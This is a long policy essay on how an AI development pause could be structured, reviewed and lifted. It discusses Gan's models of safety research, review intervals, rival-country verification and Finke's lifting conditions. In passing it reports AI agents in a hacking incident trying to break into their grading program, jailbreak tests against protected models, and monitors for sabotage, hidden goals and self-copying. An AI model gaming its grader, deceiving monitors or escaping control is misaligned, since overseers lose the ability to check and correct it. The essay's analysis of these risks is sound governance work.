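An exemption that depends on the researcher's purpose would therefore be easy to abuse. It is easier to check what happens to the results. The statute could forbid a developer to sell a model trained under the exemption or use it to build other models, and could place the model in the institute's custody when the experiment ends. It could also cap the total computing power that all exempt projects may use.

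Germany's exception had limits of this kind. It capped the number of tests, restricted their purpose, and allowed only fluids that posed no hazard to water, a stricter rule than the one for ordinary gas wells. It did not become a loophole, but it produced no research. Removing the commercial benefit keeps out companies that want to abuse an exemption, but also those that would have paid for honest experiments. If a legislature removes that benefit, it should give the institute the money and power to commission the tests itself, and give no other authority an unlimited veto.

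### How long the research might take

Gan's model shows what a government would need to know before it could promise that research will be finished in time.

The model treats safety knowledge as a stock that research adds to and that protects every later model. It measures danger as a hazard rate, roughly the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control over AI:

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

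*S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time it grows by about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the hazard halves.

The regulator in the model promises that the combined hazard from three frontier companies will never exceed 0.0492 a month. It also promises that regulation will not delay any level of capability by more than 12 months, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake.

Gan works through an example that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually everything:

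1. With no safety knowledge, merely running the final model would create a hazard of about 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling.
2. Getting from 57 times the ceiling down to the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months.
4. The research therefore takes at least 17.2 months (slightly more than the rounded figures give).
5. Development may last at most 30 months, made up of 18 months at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay.

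The minimum of 17.2 months fits within the 30 months, but the margin depends on how productive the research is. If the research is 57 percent as productive as the example assumes, the minimum rises to 30 months. At lower productivity, no policy can satisfy both promises. The real threshold is higher than 57 percent, because that figure leaves no computing power for developing the final model.

These inputs are scenario assumptions that nobody has measured. The 18 months and a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group also guessed that a strict regime of safety cases would lower the probability to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce such a drop. The figure of 2.9 months per halving therefore comes from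 a forecaster's judgement.

Many people would choose a lower probability than 75 percent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimates were 5 to 10 percent. Gan reran the scenario with lower probabilities, and the required productivity stayed the same as long as the ceiling was lowered in proportion. If the ceiling stayed the same, fewer halvings would be enough at a lower probability.

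A government that announces both how long a pause will last and how safe AI will be afterwards is promising that research will succeed at a certain speed. The WTO's Appellate Body never requires such a promise under Article 5.7. To make that promise responsibly, the government needs evidence that safety research is productive enough to keep it, so the research duty should include measuring how much a given method reduces the danger. This would be difficult, since nobody can observe the hazard of a catastrophe that has not happened, but researchers could measure something narrower, such as how much a month's work on a monitoring system lowers the share of sabotage attempts it misses.

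Gan also describes a policy called learn-then-replay, which amounts to a pause with a very demanding research duty. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and its models get no more capable. It then follows the development path it would have taken without regulation, exactly a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so a company that would have needed half of its computing power for capability research now needs only an eighth. The rest goes to safety research until development is complete.

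This policy keeps both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results don't show whether any policy can keep both. At 69 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the original full-speed scenario.

The burden falls on customers, who receive no AI services for 30 months. The company then returns to normal service, so they lose only 13 percent of the value of those services over five years. It is hard to imagine a government switching off AI for two and a half years, but better evidence would make the loss much smaller. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as the example assumes, the policy with the smallest loss would need only 7.5 months of learning, and customers would lose 4.1 percent. That policy would leave a risk of 8 percent, because learning would stop as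 soon as the ceiling could be met.

Slowing down without learning anything can increase the risk of catastrophe. One of the rules Gan examines slows development by reserving fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety research. If the research achieves nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. An early 12-month pause still lowers it by 4.7 points in the same circumstances, because the company has more computing power when it resumes and passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster. But this result assumes that the danger of advancing rises no more than proportionally with speed. If it rises faster, a pause in which nothing is learned could also increase the risk.

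Gan assumes that the company obeys the rule and that safety research does not also make models more capable. Both assumptions strengthen the case for a long pause devoted to safety research. An actual research duty could not rely on them, so it would need inspections to check compliance and limits on how developers use the results.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Under learn-then-replay, researchers do the first year of research on the weakest model in the scenario. If that research turns out to be useless for stronger models, they achieve very little in that year.

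The main argument for letting development continue for a while before pausing is that stronger models can make safety research more productive. According to Gan, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that a later pause may be worth more for this reason. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has similarly argued that current models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Stronger models can do more of the research themselves. They are also closer to the systems people fear, which matters because a method that detects clumsy deception may fail on a model that deceives well.

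The case for pausing early, however, is that the knowledge gained protects every later model, including those that would be built before a late pause. If the pause comes later, researchers will also be working while a more dangerous model is already running. Amodei's point partly supports starting now, since it implies that existing models are already good research tools.

Gan expresses the disagreement as two quantities: how much more productive safety research becomes as models improve, and how much early knowledge remains useful for later models. The table shows when a 12-month pause devoted largely to safety research would do the most good. Without a pause, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent in every row.

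| Productivity of research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

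Waiting helps noticeably only if research becomes much more productive and early knowledge loses much of its value. Even then, a pause that starts immediately achieves 44.8 of the 47.9 points of reduction. On these figures, the need for stronger models is a weak reason to delay a pause, though the scenario's inputs remain just as uncertain.

A limit on monthly risk complicates this. In the last row's scenario, no 12-month pause of this kind keeps the hazard below Gan's original ceiling. With a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 work. Research during an earlier pause produces too little that remains useful, and a later pause starts after the hazard has passed the ceiling. A regulator would therefore have to let development run close to the ceiling before pausing it, which requires a lot of confidence in the measurement of the hazard.

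Researchers could study how well knowledge carries over from weaker models to stronger ones without training anything new, because developers have kept models from several generations. A team could develop a monitoring method using only an old model, then test it on each newer one to see how quickly it stops working. If a method built on a much weaker model still works on the strongest existing one, that supports doing the research during a pause. If it fails after one generation, the case for supervised tests on stronger models becomes much better. The experiment cannot rule out a sudden change just beyond the strongest existing model, so its results would be most reliable for the next small step in capability.

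## How often to review, and what should trigger an early review

Research can change or end an AI pause only if somebody regularly compares the results with the reasons for the pause. How often to do this depends on how quickly the evidence changes, the resources a review takes, and how dangerous it would be to notice a change late.

### What counts as a review

A review has to end in a decision, whereas a progress report describes what an institution has done. The reviewers gather the evidence that has appeared since the last assessment and estimate the risk again. They then keep, change or end the restriction, and explain why.

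The WTO's Appellate Body took a similar view in 2003, in a dispute over American anti-dumping duties on Japanese steel. It held that authorities reviewing a duty must take an active role and reach a reasoned conclusion from information they gather during the review.

Outside scrutiny of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models shows what a self-written report can leave out. In its public report of August 2026, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below twofold, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

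METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and asked imprecise questions.

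Unlike a progress report, METR's work tested the evidence, but METR had no power to change what Anthropic was allowed to build. It also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Partway through a later investigation, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Reviewers of an AI pause would need that breakdown to know whether the computing power freed by the pause was going into safety research, so the statute should give them a right to it.

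### A simple rule for the interval

Reviewing too rarely keeps an unnecessary restriction in place for longer, while reviewing too often wastes money and experts' time. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how to balance the two.

Suppose evidence making the restriction unnecessary arrives with probability *r* in any month. Each month of needless restriction causes a loss of *b*, each review uses resources worth *c*, and reviews take place every *T* months.

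1. The chance that the evidence arrives between two reviews is about *rT*.
2. On average it arrives halfway through the interval, so the restriction lasts *T*/2 months too long, at a cost of *bT*/2.
3. Multiplying these and dividing by *T* gives a loss of *rbT*/2 a month from needless restriction.
4. The reviews themselves cost *c*/*T* a month.

average monthly loss ≈ r·b·T/2 + c/T

The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives T = √(2c/(r·b)).

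If a review costs $8 million, each month of needless restriction costs $4 million and *r* is 0.01, the best interval is 20 months. If the evidence is four times as likely to arrive in a given month (*r* = 0.04), the interval halves to 10 months. The approximation works when *rT* is small, and an exact calculation gives 19.4 and 9.4 months.

A regulator doesn't need to know these quantities precisely. In the 20-month example, reviewing every 10 months or every 40 months would raise the average loss by only a quarter, from $0.8 million to $1 million a month.

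The formula's most important omission is the cost of lifting the restriction wrongly. Suppose each review has a 1 percent chance of ending a restriction that is still needed, at a cost of $1 billion. This adds an expected $10 million to the cost of each review and lengthens the best interval from 20 to 30 months. If the harm would be catastrophic, the interval becomes so long that reviews would hardly ever happen. It would be better to make each review less likely to go wrong, for example by requiring independent teams to repeat the decisive experiments.

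The formula also leaves out evidence that the restriction is too weak. Suppose such evidence also has a 0.01 probability of arriving each month, and each month of delay in tightening the restriction costs 12 million dollars. Leaving wrongful lifting aside, the best review interval is then 10 months instead of 20. This omission matters a great deal for an AI pause with a fixed compute threshold, which will probably need tightening at some point.

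Finally, the formula ignores how long reviews take and assumes that deadlines don't affect how quickly evidence arrives. The EU's review of neonicotinoids took almost three years from the call for data to the conclusions, and deadlines can prompt companies and researchers to produce evidence.

### Intervals in trade law

Scheduled reviews have long been part of trade law. Under the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards, a government may temporarily restrict imports when a surge seriously injures a domestic industry. The restriction can last up to four years, or eight with an extension (ten for developing countries). The government must loosen it at regular intervals if it lasts more than one year, and must review it by the midpoint if it lasts more than three.

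Anti-dumping duties apply to goods that exporters sell abroad below their normal value. The duties end after five years unless a review finds that dumping and injury would be likely to continue or recur. They stay in place during this "sunset review", which should normally take no more than 12 months. An affected company can ask for an earlier review once a reasonable time has passed, if it submits evidence that one is needed.

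These intervals would be too long for AI. With the costs in the earlier example, a five-year interval would be best only if decisive evidence arrived about once in 75 years. A two-year interval, roughly the midpoint of an ordinary safeguard, would be best if it arrived about once in 12 years. The yearly check of the high-risk list under the EU's AI Act is closer to what an AI pause would need. The gradual loosening used in safeguards and the right to request an early review would still suit AI well.

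### How quickly the facts change in AI

The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

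The main public measure combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found this score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

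Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster.

If METR is right, a year now brings about as much progress as two years did before, so a review once due every two years is now due every year. Under the formula, doubling *r* shortens a 20-month interval only to about 14 months. The interval falls to 10 months only if being late also becomes twice as harmful.

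But more capable models are not in themselves evidence that a pause is unnecessary. Faster progress may mean that the danger is growing while safety research is not advancing, in which case reviewers need to meet sooner to consider tightening the restriction. METR was also studying a company developing at full speed, whereas a pause would slow progress by stopping large training runs, though researchers could still find ways to get better results with less computing power.

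A compute threshold that a legislature set correctly in January could be badly out of date by its first yearly review. The draft international agreement on superintelligence reports that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, which means it halves about every 7.6 months. If the underlying research went twice as fast, it would halve about every 3.8 months.

The pace may also keep changing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

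1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on how efficiently the developer uses it. Growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, so efficiency must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times.
2. Improving efficiency takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter about equally, the researchers must be working four to nine times as fast.
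3. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so by now the figure may be around ten.

Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption in step 2. But if AI keeps making researchers faster, a review interval that is right today could be too long within months. A statute should therefore let the reviewers shorten the interval themselves.

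Reviewers also need to see unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump in capability rather than lasting acceleration. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. At this pace, even a short reporting delay matters. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, a gap that the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* says now "seems like quite a while".

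Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, somebody has to build a harder one, which makes each review slower and more expensive.

A full review every year, with a short check every three months, seems a reasonable compromise. METR needed eleven weeks to examine one company, and a regulator would have to examine several and then write a decision that could survive a lawsuit. If the regulator did a full review every six months, its staff would do little else. The quarterly check could cover a few figures, such as how much computing power a dangerous capability now requires and how capable the best unreleased models are.

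### When an agreement between rivals stops working

A pause agreed between two rival countries faces an additional problem, because each must trust that it could respond in time if the other cheated. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how that response time shrinks.

In the model, one country is six months ahead of the other. Both agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months while continuing safety research. Meanwhile, their computing power doubles every six months.

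If the lagging country cheated on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. This is twice its six-month lag because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If it waits before cheating, it starts from the same capability but with more computing power, so it would catch up in 8.6 months if it started cheating after one year and 5.7 months if it started after two. In the main example, the leader can restart immediately, so it has the full catch-up time to discover the cheating.

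Gan then asks when both governments would choose to keep the agreement. Each values the agreement at 2.5, cheating without a response from its rival at 3.2, and an open race at 1.0. If one side cheats and the other notices in time, an open race follows.

1. Inspectors who would find cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month have a probability of 1 − e^(−mw) of finding it within *w* months.
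2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once *m* × *w* reaches ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The 2.2 is what a country gains over an open race by cheating successfully, and the 1.5 is what it gains by keeping the agreement.
3. Inspections cost each country 27*m*. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so *m* can be at most 0.0556.
4. The response time must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. It falls below this level at month 18.9.

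After month 18.9, inspections good enough to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. The visible gap between the two countries has not changed, so a government tracking only that gap would miss the problem.

Each row of the table makes one change to the baseline.

| Assumption | Response time needed (months) | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|---|
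| Baseline | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Restarting development takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps by making the agreement safer and so more valuable to both sides. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the probability of catastrophe over a full 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game between the governments, which moves the limit to month 25.5.

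With cheaper inspections, the agreement does not fail at month 31.8. By then only 4.2 months of the pause remain, which is too little time for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule, and the model no longer applies.

The dates depend on values that Gan chose without evidence, as the paper acknowledges. The governments in the game expect a 40 percent risk of catastrophe from an open race, but the risk is 80 percent in Gan's simulation. With the simulated risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not credible until safety research has made a race less dangerous. The agreement then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder scenario, where full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, there is less to gain from avoiding a race, and the agreement works for only 0.1 months.

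More evenly matched countries also have less time. If they start level and a 12-month lead would be decisive, the limit is 12.4 months. If a six-month lead is enough, the agreement never works. The response time shrinks in every version that starts with any, so that finding is much more robust than any particular date.

Deterrence in this model is also weak. At the start, the cheapest inspections that deter cheating have only a 32 percent chance of finding it in time. If both countries spent everything the agreement is worth to them, the chance would be only 49 percent. Either chance is enough to make cheating not worthwhile on average, but a government that feared permanent defeat would want a much higher chance of detection.

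The baseline agreement can work for at most 18.9 months, so reviews have to come well before then. The simple formula's 20-month interval would make the first review too late. Reviewers would also have to tighten the inspection standard over time, because a system that takes ten months to detect cheating is fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later. If the leading country pauses alone, its rival overtakes it after 12 months in Gan's baseline, so its first review should come even sooner.

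Gan's model does not cover repeated renewals. These could discourage cheating, because countries that expect to keep dealing with each other have more to lose by it.

### The objection about accumulated computing power

A failed pause also becomes more dangerous as computing power grows. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to Plan A, a proposed US-China agreement that would hold back software progress while computing power keeps growing.

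The essay forecasts that computing power will grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an uncontrolled surge in AI capabilities about five times as fast. If the agreement broke down in 2033, the surge would therefore be 25 times as fast as without the buildup, and one that would have lasted a year could be over in two weeks. In 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast and could be over in less than a day. A country that broke the agreement could also quickly adopt algorithms that researchers had published but regulators had banned.

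The speed-up figure of 600 is probably too high. Some experiments take weeks however many chips a laboratory has, and researchers have to wait for the results. But even a much smaller speed-up would leave governments less time to react.

Plan A would have each country build its data centres where the other could destroy them if it detected cheating. Forethought doubts that a government could detect cheating reliably and act on it within days, and doubts even more that it would choose to. Carrying out the threat would destroy both countries' data centres, along with the chip factories and robots that could rebuild them.

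The essay tentatively argues for the opposite kind of pause, which would stop the growth of computing power and let software improve slowly. If this went badly, governments could add chips later, whereas scrapping existing data centres would be very hard. The essay also says that progress through more computing power is probably safer in one respect, because large models can reason in text that people can read.

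Readers of Forethought's newsletter replied that good verification of computing power might solve most of the problems with Plan A. They also argued that software progress is less predictable and harder to govern, since someone could invent a much more efficient learning method. Chips are easier to count than software advances, but this helps a ban on new data centres at least as much as it helps Plan A.

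In Gan's earlier work on research during a pause, the same growth in computing power was a benefit because it could be used for safety research. Reviewers should therefore check how the new chips are being used. If most of them are used to serve customers or sit idle, each extension makes ending the pause riskier and adds little safety. Accumulated computing power is also a reason to lift a pause in stages, limiting how much of it developers may use at each stage.

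### Events that should trigger an early review

Some events should trigger an immediate review, whatever the schedule. Most of them could support either loosening or tightening the restriction.

| Event | When it supports loosening | When it supports tightening |
|---|---|---|
| A serious incident | Safeguards contain a dangerous model as their designers predicted | A model below the threshold causes harm that legislators expected only from larger ones |
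| A safety result | Independent teams reliably detect hidden goals in the strongest existing models | A trusted detection method fails on a newer model |
| A rival's advance | A country outside the pause is about to build the feared system anyway | The rival is relying on stolen models or research |
| A new training method | The method makes models easier to inspect | The method reaches a restricted capability with less compute than the threshold |

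The reasoning models released in 2024, for example, used a new training method that should have triggered a review. These models work through a problem step by step before answering, and developers improve them with additional training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of capability began rising faster around the time these models were released, though progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A regulator relying on the old relationship between training compute and capability would have needed to revisit its threshold.

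An incident review needs independent investigators who can see what the AI systems did. METR did one such investigation, of how AI agents behaved and worked together in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without this kind of investigation, reviewers could only guess whether a pause would have prevented the harm.

A trigger can also depend on a forecast. Under Anthropic's safety policy, one threshold is met if the company observes or expects AI-driven progress at twice the earlier pace. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. Such a trigger gives reviewers time to act before the danger arrives. But the forecast comes from the company that the rules restrict, so the regulator should be able to make its own.

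Opening a review should be easier than changing the restriction, as it is under EU pesticide law. Developers might respond by submitting every favourable study, so the statute could require new evidence and, for a safety result, confirmation by a team the developer doesn't pay.

While an early review is under way, the regulator should be able to tighten the restriction temporarily but not loosen it. Tightening it by mistake delays developers by a few months, whereas nobody can take back a model that has leaked or escaped control. The temporary change should lapse if the review does not confirm it by a set date. Otherwise, regulators could use minor incidents to tighten the restriction indefinitely.

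Good triggers reduce the need for scheduled reviews. In the formula's first example, if triggers caught three quarters of the important evidence as soon as it appeared, the best interval between scheduled reviews would rise from 20 months to 40. But triggers miss gradual change, such as a steady fall in the computing power that a dangerous capability requires. Reviewers should therefore compare the current evidence with the last full assessment, as the EU's General Court did for neonicotinoids, not just with the previous quarter's figures.

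## The conditions for lifting, and who judges them

Reviewers need to know what the evidence must show before they may end an AI pause. Legislators set these criteria, which is hard because experts disagree on what would show that a more capable model is safe.

Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* compares options for a treaty that caps the computing power developers may use to train a model. Finke calls a condition for raising the cap a "relaxation condition" and a condition for permanently ending the agreement a "termination condition". Termination is an extreme form of relaxation, since a high enough cap restricts nobody. Finke expects the cap to rise gradually, with each increase needing less evidence than a single decision to remove it.

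### How earlier treaties end

Finke looked for precedents in eight treaty regimes on weapons and the environment, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None has criteria for ending completely. Their exit clauses mostly cover countries that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

The START treaty of 1991 limited American and Soviet nuclear forces for 15 years and could be extended five years at a time. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members still do not recognise that withdrawal.

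Nuclear treaties need lifting criteria less than an AI pause does, because no amount of research will make a nuclear weapon harmless. The agreements on the ozone layer are a closer precedent. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments mainly promised to do research, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Under an AI pause, the limits would come first and the research afterwards.

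Members of a treaty with no exit clause can still end it by unanimous consent. International law also lets a member invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to leave. Finke suggests this rule might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI. That seems doubtful, because it covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating an AI pause would foresee this one.

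### What makes a good condition

Finke judges conditions by four properties. A condition is accurate if developers can meet it only when the risk has fallen, even if people try to manipulate the result. It is verifiable if nobody can reasonably dispute whether developers have met it. It preserves sovereignty if a government that changes its mind about AI still has a plausible way out. It has precedent if earlier agreements have successfully used something similar.

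Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
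| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

Progress in preparedness is the only condition that scores high on accuracy. Preparedness covers safety research and society's readiness for problems such as cyberattacks and mass unemployment. Progress in it is harder to verify than a date or an incident count, and no earlier treaty offers a successful model.

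These grades are Finke's judgements, and some look generous. Finke gives a record without incidents a medium grade for accuracy, but doubts it would show that unrestricted development was safe. Sovereignty would matter much less in a national statute, because a legislature can repeal its own law.

Verifiability may deserve a higher place in the ranking. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving discusses companies that might pause on condition that their rivals do the same. These companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how others were responding, which companies tend not to do. Governments may be little better at acting on such evidence when a decision is unpopular.

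### Five conditions and how people could game them

Developers have a lot of money at stake and will work to satisfy the wording of a condition, whether or not doing so serves its purpose. Finke notes that others may spend money to keep a restriction in place after AI development has become safe.

A legislature could rely on expert consensus to decide when to loosen a pause. For example, it might do so once 12 of a council's 15 members agree that developers can safely use three times as much training compute. Finke considers asking such a council for the overall probability of a catastrophe over the next 25 years, but governments might weigh the dangers differently from the council. Another option is a list of specific problems that researchers have to solve, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. A list leaves less room for the members' politics to affect the decision, but someone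 still has to choose the right problems.

Developers could influence the vote by funding or hiring likely council members. People who want to keep the pause could demand unanimity, so that a single dissenter could block any change. Fixed terms, a ban on payments from developers and a supermajority rule would make both tactics harder.

A technical test sounds more objective. One candidate is resistance to adversarial attacks, which try to trick a model into producing something harmful. Finke describes the tests in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which well-rewarded testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected model. None got harmful answers in all ten test cases, though many succeeded in some. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people found strategies within five days that worked in all ten.

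Even if testers found no successful attacks in 3,000 hours, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that attacks succeed less than about once in 1,000 hours, assuming a constant success rate. People more skilled than the testers could together spend 1,000 hours attacking a popular model very quickly.

A developer could train its model to pass the specific test, or choose weak testers. It could also build a model that refuses almost every request, so the condition should also require the model to be capable and useful. Opponents could keep raising the reward until somebody broke the model, or count trivial answers as harmful. The AI system might also cheat. In the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, the agents tried to break into the program that graded them, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

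A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety standards*, an early list of possible conditions, includes a safety argument that a regulator judges sufficient. A company that wanted to train a larger model might argue that the model would be unable to copy itself to outside computers, that monitors would catch it if it tried, and that the company's security system would stop it if the monitors failed. An assessor would examine each claim and check whether one flaw could defeat all three.

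The company could leave out unfavourable results, or offer well-paid jobs to the assessor's staff. An assessor that wanted to keep the pause could always ask for another study. Even an honest assessor may be too cautious, because people will blame it for a disaster but rarely for a delay. The statute could set a deadline for the decision, provide money for a second team to write the case against approval, and require the company to disclose failed experiments.

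Rival countries would find this much harder to arrange. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that an international assessor might need to see a country's most secret methods. If some of the assessor's staff came from China, the United States would expect its methods to leak, and any secret Chinese project could then use them.

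A simpler condition is the **absence of incidents**, such as two years in which existing models cause no serious harm. It would have to define "serious", since one database that Finke cites recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them caused by malicious actors. Developers could avoid reporting incidents or blame their users, and someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an incident on purpose. The condition also concerns models already in use, while the pause exists because of more capable ones. A period without incidents is therefore a weak reason to lift the pause, although an incident is a good reason to delay lifting it.

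The last option is to wait for **an institution**, such as an inspectorate for large data centres or a single global AI project. It is easy to see whether an institution exists, but a government in a hurry to lift the restrictions could open one without enough staff or power to do anything. A government that preferred the pause could refuse to fund or join it. The condition should therefore describe something the institution has done, such as inspecting every large data centre in the participating countries.

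Finke would leave the choice of technical conditions until later. The treaty would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions for the parties to approve. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A party could withdraw because of extraordinary events on four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

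Experts would probably write better conditions after watching how research went during the pause. But a government that wanted no limits could reject every proposal and wait for the treaty to run out. Developers would also have nothing specific to aim for during those five years. If training methods kept improving at the rate mentioned earlier, a fixed cap would by the end of the five years allow models that would have needed 243 times as much computing power at the start. The organisation would therefore need the power to lower the cap while it worked on the conditions for raising it.

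### How sure the decision-maker has to be

No test can make a government completely certain, so every criterion for lifting a restriction implies some level of confidence that counts as enough. A simple rule shows what that level depends on. Let *p* be the probability that lifting the restriction is safe, *U* the harm from lifting it when lifting is unsafe, and *H* the harm from keeping it when lifting would have been safe.

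1. Lifting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*U*.
2. Keeping the restriction is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pH*.
3. Lifting has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*U* < *pH*.
4. Rearranging this gives the rule: lift when *p* > *U*/(*U* + *H*).

| Cost of wrongly lifting | Probability of safety required |
|---|---|
| Equal to the cost of wrongly keeping the restriction | 50% |
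| 9 times as high | 90% |
| 99 times as high | 99% |
| 999 times as high | 99.9% |

Suppose two ministers accept the same scientific report, which puts the probability that lifting the restriction is safe at 95 percent. The first thinks a wrongful lifting would be 9 times as bad as a needless year of restriction, and votes to lift. The second thinks it would be 99 times as bad, and votes to keep the restriction. They agree about the evidence, so another experiment would make them vote the same way only if it moved the probability below 90 or above 99 percent.

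Some public disagreements about AI do concern the probability. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 percent. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Better research could in principle bring these three views closer together.

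Other disagreements are about how much harm restrictions would do. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and expects a pause to scare investors away for a long time. The disagreement is partly factual, since Grace thinks a stop is unlikely to last extremely long, but how much a lost future matters is a question of values.

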